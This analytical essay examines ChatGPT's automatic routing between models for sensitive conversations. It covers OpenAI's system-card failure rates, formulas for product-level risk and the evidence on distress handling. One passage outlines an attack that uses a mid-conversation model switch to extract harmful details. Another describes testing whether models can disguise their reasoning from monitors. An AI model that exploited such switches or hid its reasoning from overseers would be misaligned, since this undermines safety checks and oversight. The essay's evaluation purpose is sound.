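| September 28, 2025 | Sensitive and emotional topics | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for such contexts |
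| October 3, 2025 | Sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, if the user is on Auto or a non-reasoning model |
| December 2025 | Sensitive conversations | No longer a reasoning model |
| September 14, 2026 | "Safety purposes" | Not named |

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise and respond to distress better. It said the model now handled such questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking and would answer sooner. More than 170 mental-health experts worked with the company on its models' responses, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

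The announcement weakened the original reason for the design. In September, OpenAI had argued that reasoning models were safer because of deliberative alignment. A month later, it relied on special training for GPT-5 Instant, a model that answers quickly. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI had changed the fast model in between. But if OpenAI was right about GPT-5 Instant, the right training could produce equally good answers without extra reasoning.

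The new destination also changed the router's effect, depending on which model a person had selected. A flagged message still moved GPT-4o users to a different model, but people already using GPT-5 Instant stayed on it. For people using Auto, a safety switch could now reduce the amount of reasoning. A long, complicated message about a family crisis might have gone to GPT-5 Thinking because it was hard, but would go to GPT-5 Instant once the system flagged it as sensitive. The October rule did not cover people who had selected a reasoning model, and they presumably stayed on that model.

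In December 2025, when OpenAI ended automatic reasoning for free and Go users, a spokesperson told WIRED that sensitive conversations would no longer go to reasoning models. For most people, this had probably been true since October.

OpenAI then began retiring the old models that had made safety routing so contentious. It removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and set June 27 as the retirement date for GPT-4.5, which by then only paying users could reach, through their settings. Each retirement left fewer people using a model that OpenAI considered less suitable for a crisis, so ChatGPT had fewer reasons to switch models.

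When OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users on September 14, 2026, it said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". Those purposes could include handling dangerous biological and cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI also has safeguards against, as well as responding to emotional distress.

OpenAI's help page on GPT-6 contained nearly the same sentence in mid-October. The November 27 version does not, but this is poor evidence that the practice ended, because OpenAI removed the whole passage around the sentence. Most of that passage explained that Instant no longer switched to a higher thinking level for complex requests, so OpenAI seems to have been removing an outdated notice. An earlier help page for GPT-5.5 did not mention safety switching either, although the word "still" in the September note implies that ChatGPT was switching models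 for safety at the time.

OpenAI's most recent statement, on its help page for Enterprise and Edu workspaces as of November 22, 2026, is that legacy models "may still route requests automatically for safety or personal finance features". This fits the pattern of October 2025, when the router mainly moved people off older models. It may also mean that newer models handle sensitive messages themselves, but OpenAI does not say so, and the page covers only organisations.

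None of these statements from 2026 identifies which kinds of message trigger a switch or which model then answers. The last public description of both is more than a year old, and the models it named are no longer in ChatGPT.

### Should ChatGPT overrule the user's choice?

Many of the people who objected in September 2025 were adults who paid for ChatGPT partly because it let them use GPT-4o. Dev.ua, citing BleepingComputer, reported that they could not turn the routing off. One user who complained on a forum had used GPT-4o for symbolic writing and artistic dialogue, and found that GPT-5's replies were more filtered and broke the continuity of the work. Intense emotion is normal in fiction, so a router that reacts to it will interrupt novelists as well as people in trouble.

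Lex objected on grounds of consent, arguing that a company that silently changes the model delivers a different product from the one the customer selected. Lex said this could support a claim of deceptive practice under laws such as the Australian Consumer Law. Lex added that OpenAI, by citing acute distress to justify the system, implied that every rerouted user might be in crisis. Lex also contrasted the router with Sam Altman's promise, in an OpenAI post of September 16, to "treat our adult users like adults".

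Lex overstated how secret the system was. More than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would soon route some conversations regardless of which model the user had selected. But a post on a company's website is weak notice for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI had not explained how broad the trigger would be. ChatGPT did not notify users before switching models, though some saw a message afterward that GPT-5 had answered.

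The reply to the objection is that a person's safety in a crisis should not depend on having chosen the right model beforehand. OpenAI never argued this at length, but its promise to route such conversations regardless of the model selected suggests it. People pick a model for its tone, speed or skill at a task, usually when nothing is wrong. Few know how the models differ in a conversation about suicide, and someone who feels desperate is unlikely to compare them.

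This reply is more persuasive in the case of GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that the overly agreeable version, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, had affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. People who formed strong attachments to the chatbot seemed especially vulnerable. If so, the users most determined to keep GPT-4o may have included some of the people it served worst, and an option to turn off routing would have appealed to them.

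But the reply only justifies a switch for people who are in crisis, and only if the other model handles the crisis better. It does little to justify switching models when a user thanks a persona for a good summary. An operator that sets a low threshold to avoid missing anyone will interrupt many people to help a few. That can be reasonable, as it is with smoke alarms, but people with a smoke alarm know they have one and what sets it off.

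The reply is even weaker as a defence of not telling users, because OpenAI could have switched models in a crisis and told people that it had done so. One argument for discretion is that a notice that appears just after someone has confided something painful could feel like a rejection. But once users find out about unannounced switches, those who want to keep their preferred model may learn to leave out whatever they think triggers the router, including the feelings it is meant to detect.

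The dispute was also about age. OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, just after the routing test began, and Lex accused the company of applying rules for teenagers to every adult. The Decoder reported similar complaints that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. In January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate from people's behaviour and account details whether they were under 18, and let adults correct a mistake by verifying their age with a selfie. This let OpenAI apply stricter protections only to likely minors, but left open how to treat adults, who can also be in crisis.

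OpenAI had a strong case for overriding people's choice of model in an emergency, but a poor one for being so vague about what triggers a switch. It could have described the kinds of message that cause one, as Lex demanded, without giving enough detail to help people evade the system. It could also have let adults opt out of switches for merely emotional topics while keeping those for acute distress. This would require a classifier that can distinguish the two, and the reports from September 2025 give some reason to doubt that OpenAI had one.

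## Which model does a published safety claim cover?

A statement such as "GPT-5 gives safer answers" can be about a model, the router's choices or the product as people use it, and each kind of claim needs different evidence. A test might show that gpt-5-thinking breaks OpenAI's content rules less often than an older model. But ChatGPT's users benefit only if their messages reach gpt-5-thinking when it matters, and the app's instructions and filters can still change the answer they see.

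| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model | gpt-5-thinking rarely helps with dangerous requests | Tests of that version of the model, at a stated thinking level |
| The router's choices | ChatGPT sends messages that show acute distress to GPT-5 Instant | Messages that people have labelled, with a record of which model received each one |
| The product | ChatGPT rarely helps with dangerous requests | A sample of real conversations, or tests in the app with the router, instructions and filters all running |

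A claim about a single model is the easiest to check because the model's parameters stay fixed and anyone with access can repeat the test. Checking a claim about routing requires counting both the messages that should have gone to another model but didn't and the messages that were moved for no good reason. The claim also has to account for messages the router never handles, because the user picked a model or reached a usage limit, and for faults like the one on GPT-5's launch day. Even error-free routing doesn't improve safety unless the chosen model handles the rerouted messages better than the one it replaced.

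The claim about the product is the one users care about, and it is the hardest to support. It can stop being true when OpenAI changes a model, a filter, a usage limit or the router's settings.

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which cannot go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. They argue that an organisation judging the risk of a whole system needs more than documents about single models. Most of the results in OpenAI's system cards are for models, although the name "system card" suggests that the document covers the whole system.

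OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, covers a programming model and Codex, the product that runs it, in separate chapters. In the product chapter, OpenAI explains that Codex works in a closed environment, with no network access by default in OpenAI's cloud. In the model chapter, it explains how it trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo a user's edits. The network restriction would still hold if OpenAI put another model into Codex, but the training would not carry over.

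### What OpenAI tested for GPT-5

The GPT-5 system card labels six models but concentrates on two, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI put the results for the other four in an appendix. Those four include the two mini models, which handled queries once a user reached the usage limit, so people on the free plan may have used them often.

Some of the claims on the card's summary page are broader. OpenAI says all the GPT-5 models had "safe-completions" training, which teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of either complying or refusing. This claim is about training, and six models with the same kind of training can still behave differently. OpenAI also says on that page that "GPT-5" invents fewer facts and flatters users less, without specifying a model. Readers have to check the full card to find out which model improved and what it was compared with. In one test,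 for example, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking was slightly worse than o3 at protecting personal data.

OpenAI gave the most serious safety label to one model, gpt-5-thinking. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, and this required extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the label as a precaution. No fast model received the label until May 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model to be treated as High.

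For nine months, ChatGPT included both fast models without the High label and reasoning models with it. A question about growing a virus could go to either kind. OpenAI may have applied the same safeguards to both, since a filter can check a whole conversation whichever model is answering, but the label did not require OpenAI to do so.

METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested gpt-5-thinking before the launch. This was a reasonable choice for its purpose, because if the most capable model in a product cannot carry out a dangerous task, the weaker ones probably can't either. One test can therefore set an upper limit for all of them. The exception is a Pro option, which may exceed that limit because it uses more computation or a different model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

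A developer can reasonably test only its strongest model for dangerous abilities, but it has to test every model for harmful answers. Even if gpt-5-thinking declines a harmful request, gpt-5-main-mini may not, because it may be less able to recognise the harm.

### Instant and Thinking on the same tests

The most important evidence for routing is a direct comparison between the fast model and the reasoning model, which OpenAI used to publish. Its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1 had columns for Thinking and Instant in one table of safety results, and separated the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. The GPT-5.2 card used the same layout a month later.

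By mid-2026, the Instant and Thinking models had separate system cards. The May card for GPT-5.5 Instant compares its results on harmful content only with those of earlier Instant models. The comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, include GPT-5.5 Thinking but no Instant model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August ChatGPT update, again uses Instant models for comparison.

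All three cards use a test called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI collects difficult conversations based on real use, particularly ones that its models have handled badly, and checks whether a model's reply breaks its content policy. Putting the cards side by side gives these failure rates for GPT-5.5:

| Type of content | Instant, May card | Instant, August card | Thinking, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
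| Non-violent wrongdoing | 4.3% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Hate | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gore | 29.7% | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 16.4% | 5.6% |

On sexual content, Instant failed about three times as often as Thinking. Thinking's results were better than both Instant results in six of the eight categories on the cards.

The two Instant columns appear to describe the same release, since the August card lists Instant's later updates separately, yet the failure rate for hate fell from 17.3% to zero. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are not directly comparable because its test data, policies and grading methods change over time. Thinking was still probably the safer model on this test, since the differences consistently favor it. But readers can't work out the size of the gap from these cards, though OpenAI could make that possible by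 adding one column.

Updates can matter more than the difference between fast and reasoning models. In one table on the August card, the original GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 16.4% of the sexual-content conversations. A version released later in May failed on 1.1% and the June version on 3.0%, though ChatGPT's users would have seen the same name throughout.

The same happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI labels the versions in everyday chats "August" and those in Work and Codex "July". On gore, the July version of Sol, the larger model, failed 29.2% of the time, while the July version of Luna, the smallest in the family, failed 41.5% of the time. The August versions reversed the order, with Sol failing 23.5% of the time and Luna 13.5%. Changes to the test may account for some of this. Still, a conclusion in July that subscribers got the better model for violent content would have been wrong about everyday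 chats a month later.

### One menu name, two risk levels

The two models behind the GPT-6 entry in ChatGPT's menu, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, have different risk ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An appendix added in September rates GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High.

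In a test of models' ability to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded on 31.5% of the tasks, Sol on at most 5.5% and Luna on none. A subscriber who moved from Extra High to Pro therefore switched to a model in a higher risk category.

The same appendix compares the models' responses to harmful requests, and the ranking depends on the subject. On the most severe biology requests, Astra and GPT-6 Sol gave an unsafe answer 0.2% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free plan's model, 5.4%. In ordinary chats about cybersecurity, however, GPT-5.6 Luna had a safety score of 0.986, better than Astra's 0.970 and GPT-6 Sol's 0.957. Because no model in the table is the safest for every message, a router or a company that moves people between models can make some answers safer and others less safe.

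These figures cover the models' own replies, without the filters and other safeguards that ChatGPT adds. They may also describe older versions than the ones people used in ChatGPT, because OpenAI published another card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update on October 7.

### From the models' failure rates to the product's

To get from test results to a claim about ChatGPT, a developer has to know how often each model answers. Suppose that people send N messages and that model i answers a share sᵢ of them. That model answers sᵢN messages. If it fails on a fraction rᵢ of those, it produces sᵢrᵢN bad answers. Adding up the bad answers from all the models and dividing by N gives the failure rate of the product:

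R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

For an invented example, take a product with a fast model, a reasoning model and a small fallback model.

| Model | Share of messages | Failure rate | Contribution to the product's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 0.5% | 0.400% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Fallback | 5% | 2.0% | 0.100% |
| Whole product | 100% | | 0.515% |

If a company published only the reasoning model's 0.1% failure rate, the figure would be correct for that model, but the product fails about five times as often. The fallback model answers one message in twenty and causes almost a fifth of the failures.

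A claim about a particular danger requires each model's share of the messages on that topic, because a router sorts messages by content. Suppose the failure rates in the table also hold for questions about drug doses. If the router classifies these questions as simple, and many come from people who have used up their allowance, the shares might be 40% fast, 20% reasoning and 40% fallback. The failure rate is then 0.20% + 0.02% + 0.80% = 1.02%, twice the overall figure. If the router instead sends 90% of them to the reasoning model and 10% to the fast one, the rate is 0.14%, even though the models and their test scores are the same.

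Real routers sort messages in ways that affect safety. Kassem and colleagues' open-source routers sent more than 90% of harmful requests to the weaker model. An average over all messages would barely reflect this, because few people make such requests. A developer should therefore measure the share of requests sent to each model, and each model's failure rate, separately for each kind of request it makes a claim about.

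Each model's failure rate must also come from messages like those it receives in use. A reasoning model that gets the hardest questions may fail more often in use than in a test where every model answers the same questions, even if it is the best model for the hardest ones.

OpenAI's usual safety scores cannot go directly into the formula, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For the July release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it also used a method called deployment simulation, which comes much closer to representing that traffic. OpenAI sampled real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labelling to find replies that broke its rules.

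The two kinds of number can be far apart. On the difficult test, Sol failed on 5.2% of the conversations about sexual content. In the simulation, OpenAI forecast that 0.07% of all Sol's replies would break the rules on such content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The forecast rate is much lower because it covers all replies, and most messages have nothing to do with sex. For harassment, the forecast was about 8.6 replies per 100,000.

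OpenAI checked the method by also simulating GPT-5.5's replies and comparing them with its actual replies. In the median category, the estimated rate was off by a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in a model's behaviour, though OpenAI found larger errors for rarer problems.

Such forecasts for every model, together with each model's share of traffic, would provide most of what is needed for a product-wide figure. But OpenAI simulated only Sol, and it left out conversations with images or other media and those of users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. The cards also don't include a table of how many messages each model answers. OpenAI must have these numbers, because it pays for the computing, but it may regard them as commercially sensitive.

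### Is it enough to test every model?

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to publish traffic shares if it tests every model and all of them pass. This is partly right, because the product's failure rate is a weighted average of the models' rates and so can't exceed the worst model's rate. In the invented example, the company could promise a failure rate of at most 2% without disclosing anything about its router. The promise would remain true if the router changed, or broke down and sent every message to the fallback model.

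That is an advantage, but the resulting figure is almost four times too high. To advertise a figure better than 2%, a company would have to improve its weakest model or publish the share of queries it routes to each model, and either would be useful to the public.

The limit holds only if the tests match the way people use each model. Suppose the fallback model fails on 1% of easy questions and 3% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 2%. But if subscribers tend to run out of messages in the middle of hard work, the fallback model may receive mostly hard questions, and its real failure rate will be close to 3%. The test must also match real use in its instructions, thinking level and conversation length. The company also has to test and report on the worst model with particular care, but the GPT-5 card covers the mini models only in the appendix.

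A limit on the failure rate for single messages also does not apply to a whole conversation. If a model fails on 0.5% of its replies, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 40 replies is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. This problem would exist with a single model too, but routing adds another, because one model may have to continue text that a different model wrote.

A language model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own, even when another model wrote them. For example, a user might ask for help with a crime novel, and the fast model might agree to explain how a character makes a poison but give only vague details. If the next question looks harder, the router sends it to the reasoning model, which treats the agreement to help as its own. The reasoning model might then refuse to continue, or it might continue more skillfully. Its record in conversations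 it handled alone does not show which it will do, because there it may have refused the first request.

Someone who wants harmful help could exploit a change of model during a conversation by getting the weaker model to accept the premise and the stronger one to supply the details. OpenAI tests its models against attackers who adapt over several messages, but it describes these tests as direct attacks on the model, without the rest of the product's safeguards. They do not show what happens if the model changes partway through the conversation.

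Some existing tests mix models. In the deployment simulation, Sol wrote the last reply in conversations that GPT-5.5 had handled until then. Production Benchmarks also draws on old conversations, so a new model probably has to continue an older model's text in many of them. The deployment simulation covers only one pair of models, and neither test was designed to cover the switches that a product makes today. OpenAI's simulated conversations on mental health, in which later messages respond to what the model has written, appear to use one model throughout.

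A developer could fill this gap with existing methods. It could take conversations that switched from one model to another, have each model write the next reply, and compare the failure rates with those from conversations that didn't switch. The results might favour routing, since a fresh model could correct a conversation that had been going wrong. Until someone runs this test on the models in use, passing grades for every model support a claim about single messages but not about longer conversations.

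### Tests through the developer interface

Many outside researchers test a model with programs that send it questions through the company's developer interface (API) rather than the chatbot. This is faster than typing into an app and lets them name the exact model. It suits a claim about a model, but the API usually leaves out the router, the company's instructions for its chatbot, the user's stored preferences and some of the filters. Web search may also be off unless the researcher turns it on.

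In August 2025, developers and ChatGPT users could also be using different models. OpenAI's summary page lists three GPT-5 models for developers: gpt-5-thinking, its mini version and gpt-5-thinking-nano. ChatGPT answered most questions with gpt-5-main. A study of the three listed models could therefore have been right about all of them without covering the model most people were using.

Suppose a nonprofit asks several chatbots how to register and vote, and one of them gives many wrong answers. The company behind it objects that part of the test used the API, where some of the chatbot's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replies that it found similar results on the chatbot's website.

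The company's objection is sound in principle. A voter who asks about a registration deadline in the app might get a link to an official site that a program using the API would not. But the nonprofit responded in the right way by repeating the test on the website, where voters would use the chatbot. If the results there are comparable, the missing safeguards cannot explain much of the chatbot's error rate. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the nonprofit asked the same questions there, around the same date and often enough to detect a difference.

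If bad results from the API do not count against a chatbot because its safeguards were off, good results from the API should not count in its favour either. OpenAI runs most of its own content tests without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model behaves acceptably by itself, so the product may well be safer than these tests suggest. For sexual content, OpenAI adds a safeguard meant to stop graphic material from reaching users, so the model's failure rate is probably higher than ChatGPT's, but the cards do not measure how much the safeguard helps.

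Readers often lack the details they need to judge whether a result applies elsewhere. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, at least one basic setting, such as the prompt format or the amount of reasoning, was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

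A developer can misjudge its own model by testing it with the wrong settings. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health-advice test because it had configured the model incorrectly the first time.

### The same model at different thinking levels

Even when the same model gives both quick and carefully reasoned answers, it can behave differently when it has more time to think, so a safety claim also has to specify the thinking level.

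For the August card, OpenAI tested for harmful content at the lowest level that ChatGPT uses, because most use happens there, and for dangerous capabilities at the highest level. The published harmful-content scores for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cover Instant but not Extra High, which subscribers could select.

This is a sensible way to save effort if more reasoning makes a model better at following rules, as OpenAI has argued since it introduced deliberative alignment. The lowest level would then be the worst case. That assumption needs checking for each kind of request, though, because extra reasoning also makes a model more useful to anyone who gets past its refusals, so failures at Extra High might be rarer but more harmful.

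The amount of thinking can change which of two models looks more capable. OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol find flaws in web-browser software. They did about equally well when they wrote similar amounts, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum, 79.1% against 66.3%, by writing more.

Thinking also affects how well people can supervise a model. OpenAI measures whether its models can control the form of their intermediate reasoning when told to, for example by alternating capital and small letters, because a model that can do this might be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a score would be hard to interpret without the reasoning length, and OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Sol followed such instructions 23.2% of the time and Astra 60.9%.

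A safety label can also rest on a setting that users never get. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity because of how it performed at extra-high effort, although ChatGPT ran it at low effort. This mismatch errs on the side of caution. A mismatch could err the other way if a company tested a model at a high thinking level and then shortened its thinking time. OpenAI accidentally shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Extended setting in January 2026. The model and the setting's name stayed the same, but a test from December would no longer have matched what subscribers were using.

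### Model and product in the law

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both apply their main reporting duties to individual models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified "frontier model", which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a system card can serve as the report. Companies that sign the EU code promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that poses systemic risk before they put it on the market. The code comes somewhat closer to covering the product, because it asks developers to test each model with its expected uses in mind. But neither expressly requires a company to report how its router chooses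 a model or what share of messages each model answers. A small fallback model may also fall below California's threshold.

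## Did switching models make sensitive conversations safer?

OpenAI's tests show that its models became much better at handling users' distress in the autumn of 2025. It is harder to tell how much the router contributed, because OpenAI changed its default model, the router and other safeguards within a few weeks and published no results for the router alone.

OpenAI set out its main evidence on October 27, about three weeks after it updated GPT-5 Instant. It covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which means an attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI measured each of them in three ways:

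| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August's GPT-5 → October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI's estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic come closest to what people experienced. They measure how often replies fell short of the company's written guides to good and bad behaviour. But OpenAI gave only the relative change, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. It also warned that sensitive conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

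The clinicians came from a network that OpenAI had built. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the models' answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and OpenAI did not say whether they knew which model had written each one. The reviewers agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the ratings are informative, but many depended on who was judging.

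OpenAI based the automated scores on more than 1,000 conversations in each area. Language models graded a similar set of tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Those tests belong to Production Benchmarks, a set of hard cases that OpenAI builds around its models' past failures, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of people with delusions got a bad reply.

Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate progress. If a test is made up of cases that one model failed, another model of equal ability will probably do better on it. The cases may have been chosen because August's GPT-5 failed them. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% for that model to 8% for the October version, a drop of 89%, while the estimated drop in real use was 65%. For self-harm, the two methods gave similar results. The improvement was probably real in all three areas,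 but the estimates from real use are a better guide to its size.

### Evidence about the router's destinations

Nearly all these results measure how a model behaves rather than the effect of switching models. The self-harm figure for real use is a partial exception, because OpenAI credited it to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, and the changes it listed included sending conversations from other models to safer ones. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the improved model.

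The clinicians' comparison is most relevant to people who had chosen GPT-4o. After October 3, the router sent their sensitive messages to the updated GPT-5 Instant. If the ratings also hold for those messages, the switch reduced undesired replies by 39% to 52% among the sensitive messages the router detected.

The evidence for the original plan is weaker. When OpenAI announced it in September, it gave no results on distress. Those results appeared two months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers the old default model, the September destination and the October one. These are the failure rates on hard cases:

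| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 74.9% | 53.4% | 5.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1.4% |
| Self-harm: intent | 10.7% | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 14.2% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

In September, switching from Instant to Thinking gave people a model that did better on all four tests. But Thinking still failed in more than half of the hard conversations about delusions, so it was a poor model for someone with psychosis.

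OpenAI's reason for the October routing change was that GPT-5 Instant now did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking. The table only partly supports this. Instant did far better on delusions and emotional reliance, but it failed more than twice as often as Thinking on both self-harm tests. The automatic setting may therefore have moved users who wrote about suicide to a model with a worse record on that subject.

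This difference could be smaller than it looks. OpenAI gave no margins of error for the table, and its results for the same models vary between documents. In the October addendum, the failure rate for self-harm intent fell from 12.6% to 6.7% between the August and October versions of Instant. In the November addendum, both versions had a failure rate of 10.7%.

The test conversations resemble rerouted ones in that, in both, a model has to take over a conversation that has already gone wrong. OpenAI explained that the test conversations are typically very long and that the earlier replies contain bad behaviour by past models.

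### Self-harm results for later models

By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant was better for some kinds of distress and GPT-5.2 Thinking for others. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), Instant failed 0.5% of the hard cases on delusions, psychosis and mania, and Thinking failed 8.5%. On self-harm, Instant failed 6.2% and Thinking 3.7%. A router that sent all sensitive messages to one of these models would have used the weaker model for at least one kind of distress.

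OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* introduced a harder kind of test in March 2026. In a fixed test, the model writes one reply to a prewritten conversation. In the new tests, a simulated user responds to what the model writes, and OpenAI measures the share of all the model's replies that break the company's rules. This can reveal a model that follows the rules at first but breaks them after twenty messages.

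GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant. Its failure rate was 8.9% in the simulated conversations, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant, and 10.5% on the fixed test, compared with 7.7%. On a separate health test, it was also worse at judging when to ask for more information before referring someone for emergency care.

A larger setback came in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol broke the company's rules in 9.9% of replies, compared with 3.3% for the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant, a difference OpenAI described as statistically significant. An ordinary upgrade, without any router, could therefore have moved a subscriber who talked about self-harm to a model with three times the failure rate on this test.

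OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried Sol with real users, and said it would look into the disagreement. This is only somewhat reassuring, because trials like this can easily miss a change in something so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a trial with a million messages on each model would include about 500 such messages for each. If the old model mishandled 1% of them and the new one 2%, OpenAI would see about five bad replies from the old model and ten from the new one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. OpenAI said its live measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide error bars.

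In September 2026, OpenAI reported a further improvement, with GPT-6 Astra doing better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations in all three areas. OpenAI also tested Astra with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. This made the test more like the product, although in ordinary chats only people who choose the Pro option use Astra.

All these scores depend on OpenAI's own rules. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's release, thezvi saw no improvement on distress and objected that the measures record only whether a model violated the policy. A reply can comply with the policy and still do little to help the user.

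### Tests by people outside OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a less favourable comparison in October 2025. It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. The group used the developer interface, so the test left out ChatGPT's router and some of its other safeguards.

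OpenAI replied that the results did not reflect its early-October update to GPT-5 or newer protections in ChatGPT, including automatic routing to safer models. The objection is partly fair, because the test used the older GPT-5 and so doesn't contradict the clinicians who preferred the October version to GPT-4o. A gap of 11 answers out of 120 could also be due to chance. But the test provides no evidence that the original GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o on these subjects, and OpenAI had not published performance results for the router it cited in its defense.

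The Guardian reported a test of ChatGPT itself the following month. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist used the free version while playing characters with different mental health problems. ChatGPT gave reasonable advice on some milder problems, but it went along with several delusional beliefs and missed signs of danger. In reply, OpenAI again mentioned its work with mental health experts and its rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models.

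A handful of role-played conversations cannot give a failure rate, but these are useful because they took place in the app, where the safeguards OpenAI mentioned should have been running. When ChatGPT agreed with a delusion, the testers could not tell whether the system had failed to flag the message or had flagged it and still produced a bad reply. OpenAI would fix the first problem by improving detection, and the second by retraining the model that received the flagged message.

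### What a full test would measure

The benefit of safety routing depends on how many sensitive messages the system detects and how well each model handles them. Let d be the detection rate, the share of truly sensitive messages that the router sends to the destination model. Let r₁ be the destination's failure rate on such messages and r₀ the failure rate of the model that would otherwise have answered. The failure rate for sensitive messages as a whole is then

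H = d × r₁ + (1 − d) × r₀

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the destination model fails on 2% of sensitive messages and the default model fails on 10%. If the router detects 60% of sensitive messages, the overall failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. If it detects 90%, the rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. In the first case, more than three-quarters of the failures come from messages the router missed, so improving the destination model would not help much.

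OpenAI could also reach 2.8% with detection still at 60% by reducing the default model's failure rate from 10% to 4%. Improving the default model helps people whose distress is hard to detect. It also makes the router less necessary, because switching has no benefit once the default model is as good as the model that would replace it. This is roughly what happened in October 2025 for people who already used GPT-5 Instant.

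The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much routing helped GPT-4o users. If the October model reduced undesired replies by 39% to 52%, as the clinicians' ratings suggest, a router that caught 60% of sensitive messages would have reduced undesired replies by 23% to 31% overall. The 60% is a guess, because OpenAI has not published its router's detection rate.

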